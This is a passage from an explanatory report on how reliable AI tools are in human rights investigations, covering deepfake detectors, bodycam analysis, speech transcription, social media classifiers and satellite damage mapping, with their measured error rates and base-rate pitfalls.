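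If investigators hash a video on 3 March and get the same result on 9 September, the file has not changed between those dates, provided that nobody could have altered the recorded hash. The match does not show whether the video was fabricated or edited before 3 March, because a fake file also keeps the same hash as long as nobody changes it. A different hash does not mean that a copy is fake, because a messaging app that compresses a genuine video changes its data, and therefore its hash, even if the picture looks identical.

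A hash cannot show who handled the file, so investigators also keep a chain of custody. For online material to be used in court, the Berkeley Protocol calls for at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends recording who collected the item, when and from which computer, and hashing it at the time. Because storage media decay, archivists regularly recheck the hashes of a random sample of files.

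A custody log begins when investigators collect the item. If a video spent three weeks on strangers' phones before that, even a flawless log has no record of what happened to it during that time.

### Signed records from the camera

Some cameras and apps are designed to close this gap by starting the record at the moment of filming. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera or editing program records details such as when it created the file and what edits it made, and signs them with a secret cryptographic key. Others can use the matching public key to check the signature and see whether the file or its history has changed since.

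A valid signature proves only that something holding the key signed this history for this file, not that the camera's clock was right, the key was still secret, or the scene was what it seemed. A camera could produce a properly signed recording of a fake video playing on a screen, or of actors performing a scene. One of the ICC judges in the study by McDermott and colleagues raised the problem of genuine recordings of staged events.

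eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app created by the International Bar Association, is designed for recording possible evidence. Apps of this type embed data such as nearby cell phone towers and record a hash that can expose later changes. They also store footage securely instead of posting it publicly, so investigators do not have to reconstruct its path through social media.

But few people filming an attack will have such an app open. McDermott and colleagues expect ordinary phone cameras to remain the source of most important evidence for many years, partly because people prefer apps they already know and partly because phones with built-in provenance tools will probably cost more. eyeWitness has eased the problem by working with local organisations whose staff use the app. If investigators treated a missing signature as a sign of fakery, they would discard most of what people in poorer places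 record.

The Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court* warns that provenance records can also endanger the person filming if they reveal the identity of an activist or witness. WITNESS, which helps develop the C2PA standard, argues that provenance systems should not tie a recording to its maker's identity.

### How well do detectors of AI video work?

Most videos arrive without a signed history, so software that could recognise AI-generated footage would be useful. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, note that detectors score above 97% on some collections of clean AI video. To test detectors in less favourable conditions, they assembled 10,000 clips, about 70% of them wholly or partly AI-made. More than half of the source videos were YouTube footage of subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war.

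The researchers compressed every clip between one and 20 times, imitating the compression used by six social media and messaging platforms. They also included real footage with camera faults, such as low-light grain or drifting focus, because these can resemble flaws in AI video. They then ran 18 detectors and asked 225 people to judge 22 of the clips.

| Detector in the 2026 test | Fakes caught at its usual setting | Real videos wrongly flagged at that setting | Fakes caught if 1% of real videos are wrongly flagged |
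|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| People (22 clips) | 44.5% | 33.1% | – |

WaveRep did best at the strict setting in the last column but still missed about six fakes in seven. D3 was the best overall at ranking fakes above real videos, with an AUC (the measure used for HRDAG's messages in the second section) of 0.69, but it did little better than chance at the strict setting. FIRE caught every fake only because it labelled every video fake, including the real ones. The 13 AI specialists among the human viewers did no better than the undergraduates.

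Compression was a large part of the problem for WaveRep, which depends on faint traces that generators leave in the image. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing, within five rounds of compression. Skyra-RL, which is built on a model that handles both images and language, dropped from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression because the generators and subjects were different. Obtaining the original file would therefore help with losses from compression, but not with those caused by different generators and subjects.

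A test of crisis footage produced similar results. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and the generators made 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors that had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on older public collections averaged only 0.44 to 0.57 on the new one. Models trained specifically to recognise AI video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

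Both tests are deliberately difficult, and Liu and colleagues tested only detectors whose code is public. A commercial product might do better, or it might do worse on footage from places its developers did not have in mind. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test of detectors on real political deepfakes, included commercial tools, but it acknowledges that most of its samples came from American politics and that many showed the same few politicians. Its results may not apply to other kinds of footage, such as a night-time video from Sudan.

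Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS have tried to broaden the range of test material. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 artificial recordings, images and videos from many generators, along with real cases sent in by journalists and human rights workers. Roca and colleagues advise buyers not to use the collection to choose a commercial detector, because it is public and a vendor could train a product on it.

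### Why a detector score cannot settle the question

Suppose that 18 of the 900 true flags in the invented archive, or 2%, are AI fabrications. If WaveRep performed as it did in the 2026 test, its strict setting would catch two or three of the 18 and wrongly flag about nine of the 882 genuine videos. More than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. A video that passed would still have a 1.7% chance of being fake, down from 2% before screening. D3 at its usual setting would catch about 13 of the fakes but wrongly flag 387 genuine videos.

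Even a much better detector could not reveal that the video in the worked example was six months old, or that actors had staged a scene. Some uses of AI also don't make the content false, such as when an activist adds an AI-generated voiceover to real footage so that people can follow it in another language.

In 2023 WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious material from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to forensic experts. The force has worked on elections in countries including Ghana, India, Georgia and Bolivia, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026).

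Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a video submitted as evidence against protesters in Georgia, which a detector flagged as AI. Experts found that the detector had reacted to some blurring and a red circle, which an editor had added to draw attention to part of the picture. Anyone who relied on the score alone might have rejected real evidence because of an ordinary annotation.

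Another case concerned Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. The clip was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage, so it had lost its metadata and many of the fine details that detectors use. Many detectors also mainly analyze faces, which makes them ineffective for explosions, fires and other scenes common in war.

The experts also struggled with audio in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the detectors' training data lacked them, and experts who did not know the language could not easily spot a tool's mistakes. In a case involving Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a recording and helped confirm that it was authentic.

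WITNESS used such cases, together with interviews, to develop TRIED, a checklist for judging detection tools. As anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, set out, its six criteria are:

- performance on real-world material
- clear explanations of results and limits
- accessibility to the people who need the tool
- fairness across languages and groups
- regular updating
- usefulness alongside other methods of verification

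TRIED covers problems that tests like those of Liu and Liang leave out, such as paywalls and outdated tools, but it cannot replace those tests because it does not produce an error rate. Under TRIED, developers should also consider who appears in their training data. Experts who examined popular detectors' training sets found mostly white faces, and the detectors were more likely to wrongly label videos of other people as fake.

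The force's experts often recommend checking a detector's result by other means. When several tools disagreed about one image, the experts traced related accounts and compared similar pictures before concluding that it was authentic. A leaked phone call may have no landmark to match and no earlier copy to find, so investigators have to rely more on detection tools, even though poor sound makes those tools less reliable.

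### When people dismiss genuine footage as fake

Rejecting a real video can also produce a false finding, for example that there is no evidence of an attack. In recent cases handled by the rapid response force, people had publicly dismissed about a third of the genuine videos as AI-generated, according to WITNESS. This shows that the accusation is common in disputed cases, but it is not an estimate for all genuine footage, because people send the force material that is already under suspicion.

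The person shown in a video may be the one who claims it is fake. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a recording of his own public speech as a deepfake, but the force's experts confirmed that it was real. In a 2023 American lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to exclude a video by suggesting it was a deepfake, according to the Visual Evidence Lab. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from such doubts.

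Defending a genuine video against claims that it is fake is harder than exposing a fake. One impossible shadow may discredit a video, but finding no errors does not prove that it is real. Roca and colleagues define a "likely authentic" case as one in which experts found no evidence of AI manipulation, which is weaker than positive evidence of where the video came from. A strong defence might include the original file, testimony from the person who filmed it and recordings from other cameras.

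In *Al Hassan*, a case about crimes in Mali, the defence challenged videos that nobody had formally authenticated. In its 2024 judgment, the ICC found them reliable because a witness recognised some of the places, a geolocation expert identified the same likely locations, another expert analysed the metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. None of this evidence would have been conclusive on its own.

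### What the TRUE project has found about courts

The TRUE project at Swansea University studies whether deepfakes are reducing trust in "user-generated evidence", which is footage and other recordings that ordinary people make on their own devices and that later reach a court. The project runs from 2022 to 2027 and combines an analysis of trials with large online experiments and mock juries, according to Swansea University's *The impact of deepfakes on trust in user-generated evidence* (2022). Its researchers say in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the dismissal of real footage is one of the biggest dangers.

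So far, ICC judges seem less worried. McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 of them for the project between October 2022 and March 2025. Nine already knew the term "deepfake", and two of the others first learned about it from the researchers' paperwork. The judges did not expect a lawyer to get real evidence excluded just by calling it fake. One said the test was reasonable doubt, not "all doubt".

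The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in 2022 in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The judges accepted an explanation for the difference and held that pointing to "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated. A later section covers who has to prove authenticity and how firmly.

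The interviews are a good guide to how judges think about the problem, but they do not show how well judges would recognise a fake. They also ended before some of the most capable video generators appeared. The interviewers reassured one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the type of video seen in such trials. That now looks optimistic, because reviewers in the crisis-footage test by Liang and colleagues recognised only 52.9% of the videos from commercial-style closed generators as artificial.

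Hausknecht's research for the project, on national prosecutions of international crimes, found that lawyers challenge the relevance of user-generated evidence, and what it can show about the defendant's guilt, much more often than its authenticity. An ICC judge gave the example of a video from the market in Timbuktu in which it was clear that a man was being flogged, but not who was flogging him.

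## How often are the detection models wrong?

Published error rates depend heavily on the task and on how researchers count mistakes. In 2026 tests on police body-camera footage, the best general-purpose models misjudged about a quarter of one-minute clips, and about one in seven of the events the best system reported had no support in the recording. Speech software gets most words right but often credits them to the wrong person. A classifier for Brazilian posts about gunfire had a precision of 94% or 71%, depending on whose labels the researchers treated as correct. Investigators cannot assume that any of these figures holds for their own archive.

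### Actions in police video

Police body-camera footage is a useful test for human rights work because it is shaky, often dark, and full of people moving and shouting at once. For *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected publicly available footage and tested whether models could recognise what officers and civilians were doing. The collection holds 185 hours of video from police in Washington, D.C., Texas, California and Illinois, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

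The researchers tested 12 models. On one-minute clips, the most accurate were right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11% of the time. The widely repeated figure of one error in four therefore describes only the best models, and it averages easy and hard actions together. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues single out "Weapon Out" as an action that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, often got wrong. An investigator looking for drawn weapons should expect worse results than the average.

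Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for real-world use. That standard is reasonable for software whose output goes straight into a record, but too strict for software that only decides which clips a person watches first. Russakovsky, who led the research, thinks AI could cut review time a hundredfold or more. The team did not test the specialised products that police departments already buy, and several of the models it tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

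Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested newer models on a harder task than answering questions about a short clip. Each model had to list the events in a whole recording, with start and end times, and assign each event to one of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use. It also had to transcribe the speech and label each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The test set was small, with 118 minutes of footage across 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces.

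Two other AI models generated a draft of the reference list of events, and two people corrected it against the recordings. A system's event counted as correct if it had the same type as an event on the list and overlapped enough with it in time. Mustafa and Husain measured overlap by dividing the time the two intervals share by the total time they cover together, and required at least 0.3. For example, if the list has a handcuffing from 10:00 to 10:20 and the system puts it at 10:10 to 10:30, they share 10 seconds out of 30, so the overlap is 0.33 and the event counts as correct.

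They then combined precision and recall into a single score called F1:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. A separate AI model checked whether each reported event was visible or audible in the recording.

| System | Event F1 | Reported events without support | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
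| The researchers' hybrid | 63.1% | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0% | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7% | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

The hybrid combines separate video and audio models and uses GPT-5 to sort the results. About 86% of its events had support, but its F1 was only 63.1% because missed events, wrong types and poor timing also lower F1. Even among its correct events, the average overlap was just 0.44. Investigators can use such a timestamp to decide where to start watching, but not to show that two things happened at the same moment, which was the most serious claim about the cameras in the Rio investigation.

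The small differences at the top of the table are not robust. Mustafa and Husain calculated the overall F1 by grouping the recordings by how publishers had released them, then averaging the groups' scores, weighted by the number of videos. Averaging their results for short, medium and long recordings in the same way gives 60.2% for the hybrid and 55.1% for Gemini, which doubles the gap. The test recordings also influenced how the researchers worded their prompts, and the footage was public, so the hosted models may have been trained on it.

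To check the AI judge, two people labelled 100 of the events without knowing its answers. The judge agreed with the labels they settled on for 96 of them. It accepted one of the 25 events they considered unsupported, but with so few examples, the true rate of such mistakes could be almost one in five. It also rejected three of the 75 events they considered supported. Because it made both kinds of mistake, the unsupported rates in the table could be too high or too low.

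News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, mostly because something serious happened in them. Routine footage contains long stretches of an officer driving or waiting, and each stretch is another chance for the software to report an event that did not occur. The share of reported events that are unsupported could therefore be higher for a full archive than for this selection.

Some systems try to catch these mistakes by analyzing footage twice. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes one that divides police footage into 30-second windows and must re-examine a window before citing it in an answer. This should help when a search retrieves the wrong window, but it is less likely to help if the model mistakes a phone for a gun, since the same model analyzes the footage both times.

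### Words and speakers

The usual measure for transcripts is word error rate, which compares the software's text with a reference transcript made or corrected by people:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference

*Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability* (Field, Verma and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 1,040 traffic stops by one American police department in a single month. It tested speech models on 20 stops, chosen because the models had not been trained on the main officers' speech. Error rates differed widely between speakers. Further training on police speech reduced the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, from 29.6% to 18.3%.

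That overall figure mostly reflects the officers' speech, because they wore the microphones and spoke most of the words. The improved model's error rate was about 13% for officers and between 44% and 49% for drivers and passengers. Members of the public stood further away and spoke briefly, and even human transcribers often marked their speech as unintelligible. Field and colleagues see an advantage in this gap, because reviewers could monitor officers without exposing much of what civilians say. In a human rights investigation, however, the badly transcribed speaker may be the victim.

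Some errors are also hard to recognise. In one recording, a human transcriber heard an unintelligible word followed by "expired like December". The standard Whisper model transcribed this as "the fire started in December". Additional training fixed this line, but Field and colleagues found the remaining invented passages harder to spot because they sounded like things people say at a traffic stop. Someone searching an archive for arson would find this recording and could discover the mistake only by listening to the audio.

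Those error rates also apply only when somebody has already marked where each officer speaks. When software had to find the officers' speech on its own, the word error rate for that speech rose from 12.8% to 31.5%. Added words rose from 2.9% to 11.9%, partly because the software mistook nearby voices for the officer's, and missing words rose from 4.0% to 11.6%.

Word error rates are lower in the 2026 test by Mustafa and Husain, but speaker errors remain common. Their best system got 5.7% of words and 27.7% of speakers wrong. The speaker errors include lines missing from the system's transcript, which the researchers counted as wrongly attributed. The word error rates may be slightly too low, because people made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which favours systems whose transcripts resemble Whisper's.

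Eric Piza and Savannah Reid of Northeastern University found the same imbalance in a larger American study. They compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 videos of 73 incidents, about 23 hours of footage from one large police department. According to *AI vs. human transcription*, the software captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were talking. The study measured how similar the transcripts were, so its results do not translate directly into a percentage of wrong lines. Piza and Reid consider AI transcripts suitable for searching large collections, but not for uses that depend on who said what.

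Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) begins with a police encounter in Heber City, Utah, where *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The transcription software picked up the film's dialogue, and the program that drafted the police report wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Any reader would catch that error, but if the film had been a crime drama, the report might have contained a believable threat that nobody at the scene had made.

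*DeEscalWild* (2026), which builds a training resource from real police encounters, reports that speaker-separation software often merges people with similar voices or roles, such as two officers giving commands, into one person. It may also count one person as two if a name comes up partway through and the label changes from "officer" to that name. The software performs substantially worse on longer recordings. Most of these problems arise in a police raid, where many officers shout similar orders for hours.

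Transcripts can still help reviewers find relevant material. Voigt, Camp and colleagues analysed New York police encounters in *The Study*, as part of court-approved monitoring of the city's stop-and-frisk practices. Retired judges or the court monitor's team had already assessed 2,858 of these encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*, the software classified recordings as stops with over 80% accuracy from language alone. That is a good result if half the encounters were stops, but if four-fifths were, labelling every recording a stop would do almost as well.

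With the software's help, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops by watching a quarter of the footage. A random quarter would contain about a quarter of the stops, so the ranking at least doubled the number found per hour of viewing. Up to half would still be in the unwatched footage. The total includes only stops that the manual auditors had found, so any they missed do not count against the software.

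### Posts about the war in Ukraine

The choice of measure can hide many of a model's errors, as an early text classifier shows. For *Detecting Human Rights Violations on Social Media during Russia-Ukraine War* (2023), Nemkova, Ubani and colleagues collected more than 2.3 million posts from 95 public Telegram channels, some leaning towards Russia and others towards Ukraine. They drew a random sample from each channel and split 3,076 posts into 15,693 sentences. Native Russian speakers marked sentences that mentioned the killing of civilians, the destruction of civilian buildings, rape, torture, execution or the mistreatment of prisoners. They marked 273 sentences, a base rate of about 1.7%.

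The final model was a version of BERT, an earlier type of language model, and it had an F2 score of 0.71. F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = (5 × true flags) ÷ (5 × true flags + 4 × missed items + false flags)

The F2 score weights a missed item four times as heavily as a false flag, which suits a search for possible atrocities. However, these invented cases for an archive with 273 relevant sentences show that models with very different behavior can all have an F2 of 0.71.

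| Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 184 | 89 | 20 |
| 71% | 71% | 194 | 79 | 79 |
| 50% | 79% | 217 | 56 | 217 |
| 40% | 88% | 240 | 33 | 361 |

The top row suits a team with one reviewer and little time. A team that must not overlook a massacre would prefer the bottom row, although more than half of its flags would be false. A team choosing a model needs to know the precision and recall as well as the F2 score.

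The labels are also uncertain. One person labelled every sentence. Two annotators then rechecked the posts in which that person had found a violation, an equal number in which they had found none, and any others that an early version of the classifier had flagged. Agreement between the two annotators was only moderate, and a Russian-speaking political expert settled their disagreements.

This was an efficient way to check rare items, but it may have overestimated the recall used to calculate the F2 score. A violation that the first reader overlooked could enter the list of correct answers if the early classifier found it. If both missed it, the sentence probably stayed in the data as irrelevant, and a later model that also labeled it irrelevant would be scored as correct.

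A correct label means only that a sentence mentions a possible violation, not that the violation happened. In one of the positive examples, an office of the self-declared, Russian-backed Luhansk republic makes a claim about civilian casualties from shelling.

General language models are now used for much of this work. In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) tested five models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Claude 2. They gave the models 1,000 Russian and Ukrainian posts and compared the answers with human labels. Some prompts only described the task, while others also included a few worked examples, and the instructions were in either English or Russian. Writing the instructions in the language of the posts improved the results, particularly for the open models. GPT-4 and the other closed models did well from a description alone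 and gained little from examples. Both models and people had trouble with indirect or ambiguous references.

*Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) also uses Telegram posts, but takes 500 that mention a violation and 500 that do not. A balanced set like this reduces the labelling needed to compare models, because half the labelled posts are relevant, but it is a poor guide to the number of false flags. A model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 90% on the balanced set, but only about 14% at the original sample's base rate of 1.7%.

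### Posts about gunfire in Rio

Analysts at Fogo Cruzado, a Brazilian organisation that records shootings, used to find many of them by searching Twitter for certain words. Some of these words also appear in posts that have nothing to do with gunfire. "Tiro" means "shot" but also "I take", and "tiroteio", a shootout, appears in a popular saying about being more lost than a blind person in a shootout. *Into the crossfire* describes a classifier, also based on BERT, that separates real reports of gunfire from other posts.

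Belisario, Hale and Rocher tested the model against two sets of labels. In a set of 6,724 posts from 2023, they counted a post as a real report if Fogo Cruzado had replied to ask for details. On this set, the model had a precision of 71% and a recall of 91%. Belisario also read a smaller set of 1,211 posts and corrected the labels, changing 147 from irrelevant to relevant. On this set, the model had a precision of 94% and a recall of 87%.

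Most of the difference in precision comes from the labels. Analysts did not answer every genuine report. They might have missed a post, already recorded the shooting, or avoided the user for their own safety. In the larger set, the researchers counted 697 flags as false, but an unknown number of those were correct.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, though it depends on one reader who also helped develop the model. In a separate check, Belisario labelled 300 posts without seeing the model's labels, and the labels matched on 95% of them. The smaller set also had an unusually high share of real reports. Its error counts imply that about 470 of the 1,211 posts, or 39%, were relevant. Precision would be lower in a stream of posts from all over Brazil, where people mostly use the same words for other things.

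To train the model, the researchers mainly used posts that had received a reply as examples of reports, but analysts avoided replying to people who showed signs of involvement in crime. The model may also be worse at recognising these people's reports if they describe shootings in different words from their neighbours. A test that uses replies as the correct answer would not reveal this.

Fogo Cruzado's analysts also used the model in their daily work for five weeks in 2023, which is more practical use than most classifiers in this field get. It processed 21,871 posts, and the analysts estimated that over 60% of the reports it identified were valid and led to new records. The average number of replies from the Rio account rose from 17 to 24. The tool was associated with nine extra replies a day in a comparison with Fogo Cruzado's team in Bahia, which did not have it. The analysts said that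 checking a report still took longer than finding one.

### Destruction in satellite images

Models applied to satellite images usually classify whether an attack has changed a building or a small square of ground, called a tile. The correct labels come from people who have compared images from before and after. In Amnesty International's Darfur project, these people were volunteers who looked for villages and signs of their destruction. Researchers then used the volunteers' labels for transfer learning, in which a network already trained on other images is adjusted with new examples. This requires far fewer labels than training one from scratch.

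Volunteers can label huge areas, but a model trained on their labels can repeat their mistakes. If most volunteers miss burned huts that are the same colour as the soil, the model learns to miss them too. A test that uses the same volunteers' labels would then count each missed hut as a correct answer. A fairer test would use labels from specialists or reports from people who visited the villages.

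Other projects use radar, which works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo, which usually changes when a building collapses. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) uses a series of radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. The images' pixels are about 10 metres across, so they may show a flattened apartment block but not a shell hole in one wall. Construction, floods and snow can also change the echo.

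One simple radar method compares each pixel's average echo before and after a given date and divides the difference by the pixel's normal variation. A large result suggests damage, and investigators choose the cut-off for "large", which works like a classifier's threshold. If undamaged pixels exceed the cut-off 1% of the time, a map of a million undamaged pixels will contain about 10,000 false marks.

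Even in wartime, most buildings in a city are usually still standing, which greatly reduces a damage detector's precision. Suppose a detector has the same recall (90%) and false positive rate (1%) as the one in the invented archive. Its developers test it on 1,000 tiles, half of them damaged, and investigators then run it on two invented cities of 100,000 tiles each.

| Invented example | Damaged tiles | True flags | False flags | Precision |
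|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 500 | 450 | 5 | 98.9% |
| City with 2% damage | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 64.7% |
| City with 0.2% damage | 200 | 180 | 998 | 15.3% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Precision also varies within a city. About 96% of flags would be correct in a heavily bombed district where 20% of tiles are damaged, but only about 8% would be in a quiet district where 0.1% are damaged. A flag on an isolated clinic in a quiet district is therefore much more likely to be false, although a single strike on a clinic may be what investigators need to document.

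Repeated monitoring adds false flags. If investigators run the detector on 12 monthly images of the city with 2% damage, and its mistakes are independent from month to month, it will wrongly flag more than 11,000 of the 98,000 undamaged tiles at least once. Investigators can remove most of these false flags by requiring a tile to be flagged in two consecutive images, because a destroyed building normally stays destroyed for a while. In a related approach, Mueller and colleagues' 2021 study of Syrian cities smoothed the model's results across neighbouring places and successive dates.

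Smoothing works less well when a mistake persists. A new building site looks different from the old picture every month, so it will pass a two-month test. Smoothing can also erase a real strike that destroyed only one building, because the neighbouring tiles show no damage.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The studies differ too much to rank their results or to conclude that models are better at text than at video.

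| Study | Task and test data | Source of the correct labels | How common the target was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues | Police actions, clips from 185 hours of video | 33 students | Varied by action; the most serious were rare | 77% accuracy on one-minute clips (best models) |
| Mustafa and Husain | Events in 27 police recordings | AI proposals, corrected by two people | Recordings chosen because they showed encounters | F1 of 63.1%; 13.6% of events unsupported |
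| Field and colleagues | Words in 20 traffic stops | Corrected human transcripts | Does not apply | Word error rate of about 13% for officers, 44–49% for the public |
| *AI vs. human transcription* | Words and speakers in 176 police videos | Human-edited transcripts | Does not apply | Words mostly captured, speakers noticeably worse |
| Nemkova and colleagues (2023) | Violations in 15,693 Telegram sentences | Annotators and a political expert | 1.7% | F2 of 0.71 |
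| *Into the crossfire*, corrected labels | Gunfire reports in 1,211 posts | One researcher | About 39% | Precision 94%, recall 87% |
| *Into the crossfire*, replies | Gunfire reports in 6,724 posts | Whether analysts had replied | 28% | Precision 71%, recall 91% |

The Telegram score of 0.71 and the Rio precision of 71% measure different things. The first gives extra weight to recall, while the second ignores missed posts. The Telegram model also had a much harder search, since about one sentence in 57 was relevant, compared with more than a quarter of the Rio posts. The Princeton accuracy of 77% and the British F1 of 63.1% do not show that newer models are worse, because a system can correctly answer a question about a one-minute clip without finding where anything starts or ends.

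Comparisons between models are safest within one study, where every model is tested on the same items and labels. *Into the crossfire* compares the language model with Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that looks at which words appear and ignores their order. On the corrected labels, Naive Bayes had a precision of 91% and a recall of 78%. The language model did clearly better, finding roughly 40 more of the 470 real reports with fewer false flags. Still, a small organisation without a programmer for the newer model would have got most of the benefit from Naive Bayes.

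### Where errors cluster

Errors are rarely spread evenly through an archive. In the British test, the hybrid's event F1 was 68.3% on recordings under two minutes and 53.0% on those over five minutes. On the three recordings of mostly shouting or crowd noise, it was 49.7%. Every other system also did worse on long and noisy recordings than on short ones. Trusting results when two models agree therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because both models may fail on the same protest footage.

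Models have trouble with rare objects and actions because training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples. If 10 examples out of 10,000 show a drawn weapon, a model can miss all 10 and still have a very low total error. Developers can give the rare examples more weight, but 10 pictures still show only a few of the angles, hands and lighting conditions in which a weapon may appear. The shortage of examples also makes the published score for a rare class unreliable, because one or two lucky answers can change it a lot.

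Models are usually weaker in languages with less written material to learn from. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias* covers part of this problem by giving models instructions in Lingala and Burmese, as well as in more widely used languages. Slang and indirect speech also make errors more likely. In the Rio test, the misclassified posts were longer than average and more likely to contain emojis. Analysts also noticed that the model confused song lyrics with real reports, though one of them pointed out that people can make the same mistake.

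Regional differences affect image models too. A model that has learned to recognise collapsed concrete apartment blocks may not recognise a burned village of thatched huts, which leaves dark circles on the ground instead of rubble. Skin colour, accent and gender may also matter, though not every study finds a difference. Field and colleagues found no significant gap in transcription accuracy between black and white speakers or between men and women, but their test covered only 20 stops and could easily have missed a moderate gap.

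Clustered errors can distort a finding even when the overall figures are good. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 relevant videos in the invented archive show daytime attacks and 100 show night attacks. The detector finds 860 of the daytime videos and 40 of the night ones. Its overall recall is 90%, but it has missed 60% of the night videos. If one side in the conflict attacks mostly at night, a report based on the flagged videos will understate that side's responsibility.

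### Taking a model to a new conflict

Developers often test a model on items that closely resemble its training material, such as other frames of the same explosion. HRDAG's scores for chat messages fell in a more careful test (see the second section), and the scores of AI-generated video detectors fell much further on unfamiliar footage.

The Rio researchers trained their model on posts from before January 2023 and tested it on later ones, which included new events and new place names. Field and colleagues kept the officers in their test out of the training data. But the Rio model was tested only in Rio, and the traffic stops all came from the same department in the same month, so neither test shows how accurate the models would be elsewhere. For example, an investigator might use the gunfire model in Mozambique, where people also write in Portuguese but use different slang.

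A new conflict usually changes the base rate, which investigators can account for with the formula from the first section. But the formula works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and they often change too. Suppose investigators use the hypothetical detector in another war, again with 1,000 relevant videos in a million. The munition there is a different colour, and many videos show irrigation pipes that look similar. If recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate rises to 3%, the detector produces 600 true flags and 29,970 false ones. Its precision drops from 8.3% to about 2%, and it misses 400 relevant videos instead of 100.

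Categories chosen for one conflict may also not suit another. Nemkova and colleagues chose their categories of violation because they were relevant to the war in Ukraine. In a conflict where the main abuses are forced displacement and the denial of food, a model could apply those categories perfectly and still miss most of what matters. This would not show up in the original test scores, because the annotators never looked for those abuses.

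Radar maps have a similar problem because researchers have developed many of the methods on earthquakes and floods as well as wars. An earthquake damages a city on one known date, so an image from the week before and one from the week after are enough. Shelling may continue for months while residents repair some buildings and demolish others. A detector that works well after an earthquake can mark these repairs as damage.

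The safest evidence is a test on material from the new conflict, including items that the model did not flag, with separate results for each major language, region and type of footage. Developers can prepare for this by excluding an entire city or war from the training data and then testing the model on it, instead of holding back random items from every place. A team that uses a hosted language model should also repeat the test when the provider updates the model, and run each test more than once, since the model's answers can vary. Mustafa and Husain ran each of their systems only once, so some of the 2.5-point gap between their hybrid and Gemini could be due to chance.

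## How well do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers can remove most of a detector's false flags, but they let some through and throw out some true ones. They make more mistakes when software has already suggested an answer, and they miss more when what they are looking for is rare. The experiments on this come mainly from medicine, fingerprint examination and laboratory psychology. None tested human rights investigators, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes investigators will make than to how often they will make them.

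### The reviewer as a second detector

A reviewer has a recall and a false positive rate, just as a detector does. Suppose a reviewer of the invented archive accepts 95% of the 900 true flags and 10% of the 9,990 false ones. That leaves 855 true flags and 999 false ones, so precision rises from 8.3% to about 46%. More than half of the accepted videos still do not show the munition, because the reviewer started with about eleven false flags for every true one.

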